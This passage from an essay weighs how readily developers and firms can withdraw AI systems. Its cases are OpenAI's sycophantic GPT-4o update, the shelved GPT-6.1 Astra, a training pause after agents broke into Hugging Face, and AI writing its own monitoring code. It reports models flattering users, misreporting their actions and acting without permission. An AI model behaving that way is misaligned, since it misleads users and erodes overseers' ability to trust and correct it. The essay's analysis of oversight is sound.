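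OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the mistake. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main score that had kept sycophancy in check.

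Before OpenAI launched the update, some of its expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. They didn't specifically mention sycophancy, and OpenAI's pre-launch tests didn't check for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Results looked good on the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, where OpenAI measured thumbs up and down, direct comparisons between answers, and how much people used the model. OpenAI launched the update because those users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

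The trial was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of signal as the training. If an AI learns to earn approving clicks, it will look better when judged by the number of approving clicks. The insurer would make the same mistake if it trained its AI to reduce complaints and then judged it by the number of complaints.

OpenAI corrected the problem quickly once the update was public. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

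This supports the optimists on speed, since public complaints and the company's own monitoring exposed the fault within days. It also shows why customers are an unreliable safeguard, since users in the trial had preferred the faulty version. Conditions for noticing and reversing the fault were unusually favorable. Anyone could see the flattery and post a screenshot, OpenAI still had the earlier version, and nobody had to hire or train people. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, all with the same default personality, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. With that many users, the fault was easy to spot, but a dangerous reply to only one user in 10,000 would have reached 50,000 people.

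OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the metrics looked good. That would give the experts' unease more weight next time. The company would still have to judge which concerns are serious enough, since it might never release anything if every slight concern blocked a launch.

Removing GPT-4o altogether was harder than removing the update. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI finally retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over objections. By then, the company said, only 0.1% of users chose it each day, but that was still hundreds of thousands of people. The protests show that customers can delay a withdrawal as well as demand one, especially when they have grown attached to the product. They don't show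 that users wanted the flattery back, because the model they were defending no longer had the April update.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI caught the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could depend on it. The company confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it wouldn't release the model, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had got worse in two respects. It misreported its actions, and it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

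OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given its programming agent, Codex, and counted signs of serious misaligned behavior. GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many as the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Sol, however, had behaved worse than the model before it. An organization waiting for an upgrade to fix a misaligned system should therefore allow for the chance that the next version behaves worse, even if it is more capable.

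The cancellation is better evidence that internal testing works than that market pressure does, since no customer had left. OpenAI gave up a more capable product while competing hard for customers, so commercial pressure doesn't always decide the outcome. Cancelling was also about as easy as it will ever be, because customers could keep using their existing models.

Cancelling a misaligned model doesn't show how many faults the developer's tests miss. Suppose a developer builds 20 models, four of which are seriously misaligned, and its tests catch three of the four. It cancels those three, and the public hears about three responsible decisions. The fourth goes on sale with test results as good as those of the 16 sound models. If it misbehaves only in situations that no test covers, its customers may be slow to find out. Christiano's argument is about models like the fourth, so the Astra case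 neither confirms nor refutes it.

### Withdrawal by the developer

In both cases, OpenAI withdrew a model and other models continued the work, so it took no work back from AI. A developer can withdraw a model for all users at once, while a customer can only end its own use.

| Event | Who decides | Who does the work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reverses the GPT-4o update | The developer | The previous version |
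| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | The developer | Models that customers already use |
| The insurer's supplier withdraws its model and has no replacement | The developer | Nobody, until the insurer finds people or another AI |
| The insurer returns claims to handlers | The customer | People |

The developer can test the model in thousands of invented situations and compare reports from many customers, but only the insurer knows whether the plumber said what the file claims. If the insurer finds a fault that the developer disputes, it may have to take the work back from the model while other customers keep using it.

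A developer can also harm its customers by responsibly withdrawing a model. Suppose the developer discovers that its model falsifies records and switches it off for two weeks. The insurer receives about 4,800 claims in those ten working days, but its four specialists can settle only about 950, so nearly 3,900 families and businesses have to wait. A developer that knows this will hesitate to switch the model off, so the insurer's lack of a fallback makes the developer less likely to correct the model for all its customers. The developer could reduce this problem by keeping an older version available, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

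A developer can't withdraw a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained a delay to such a release by saying that once weights are out, "they can’t be pulled back", Samaa TV reported. An insurer that runs such a model on its own computers doesn't have to fear that a supplier will switch it off. But if researchers find a dangerous fault, each firm has to hear about it and decide for itself to stop using the model, and some won't.

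### Could AI companies take back their own work?

AI companies also delegate work to AI, including work on the next models. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

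If the engineers went back to their 2024 pace, they would produce about 2% as much code as they do now. That figure exaggerates the loss, because the amount of code can grow much faster than its value. But at that pace, Anthropic probably couldn't run all its present systems and would have to decide which ones mattered most.

Research looks easier to take back from Claude. People still led about three-quarters of it in August and nearly all of it six months earlier, so few can have forgotten how to lead it. That could change quickly if Claude's share keeps growing as it did between February and August. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. If those models misjudge who led a project, which is most likely if they are misaligned, the company will misjudge how much it depends on Claude.

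AI companies have shown that they can stop some work. OpenAI paused certain training of its most advanced models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July 2026. It held back some larger training runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements, and restarted one on August 28. The pause was voluntary and had a commercial cost. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted, days before OpenAI announced its measures, that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Kulveit and colleagues would expect the more cautious firm to fall behind, but a pause of a few weeks is too short to test that.

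Stopping a training run is much easier than doing without AI, because the company's other models can keep working. If a company distrusted its newest model, it would probably go back to an older one before it went back to people. That would be a sensible first step and would help if the fault were new, but the older model may have the same fault. OpenAI says it trains models partly on good answers written by people or by existing models, so a fault in one model can carry over to the next.

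The safety tools might be compromised as well. If Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's code, it presumably writes some of the software that monitors Claude. Christiano anticipated that once AI systems can outthink people, the defenses against them will have to use AI too, and may develop the same faults. An AI company could keep people writing and reviewing the monitoring software even if AI did everything else. This software would be a small share of the company's code, so keeping people on it would take modest work compared with taking back the rest.

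A company can also limit how much it depends on a new model until it knows the model better. In 2026, OpenAI introduced an alignment test that can block even its own staff from using a model. For an AI company, this is the equivalent of checking an AI before handing it any claims. The test can't detect a fault that appears only after months of use, by which time the staff may have built their work around the model.

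A drill would be a better measure of an AI company's dependence on its models than any count of the code they write. One team could work for two weeks with an older model and then for two weeks with none, while the company records which tasks slow down and which stop. Staff might resist, as some developers did when METR asked them to work without AI.
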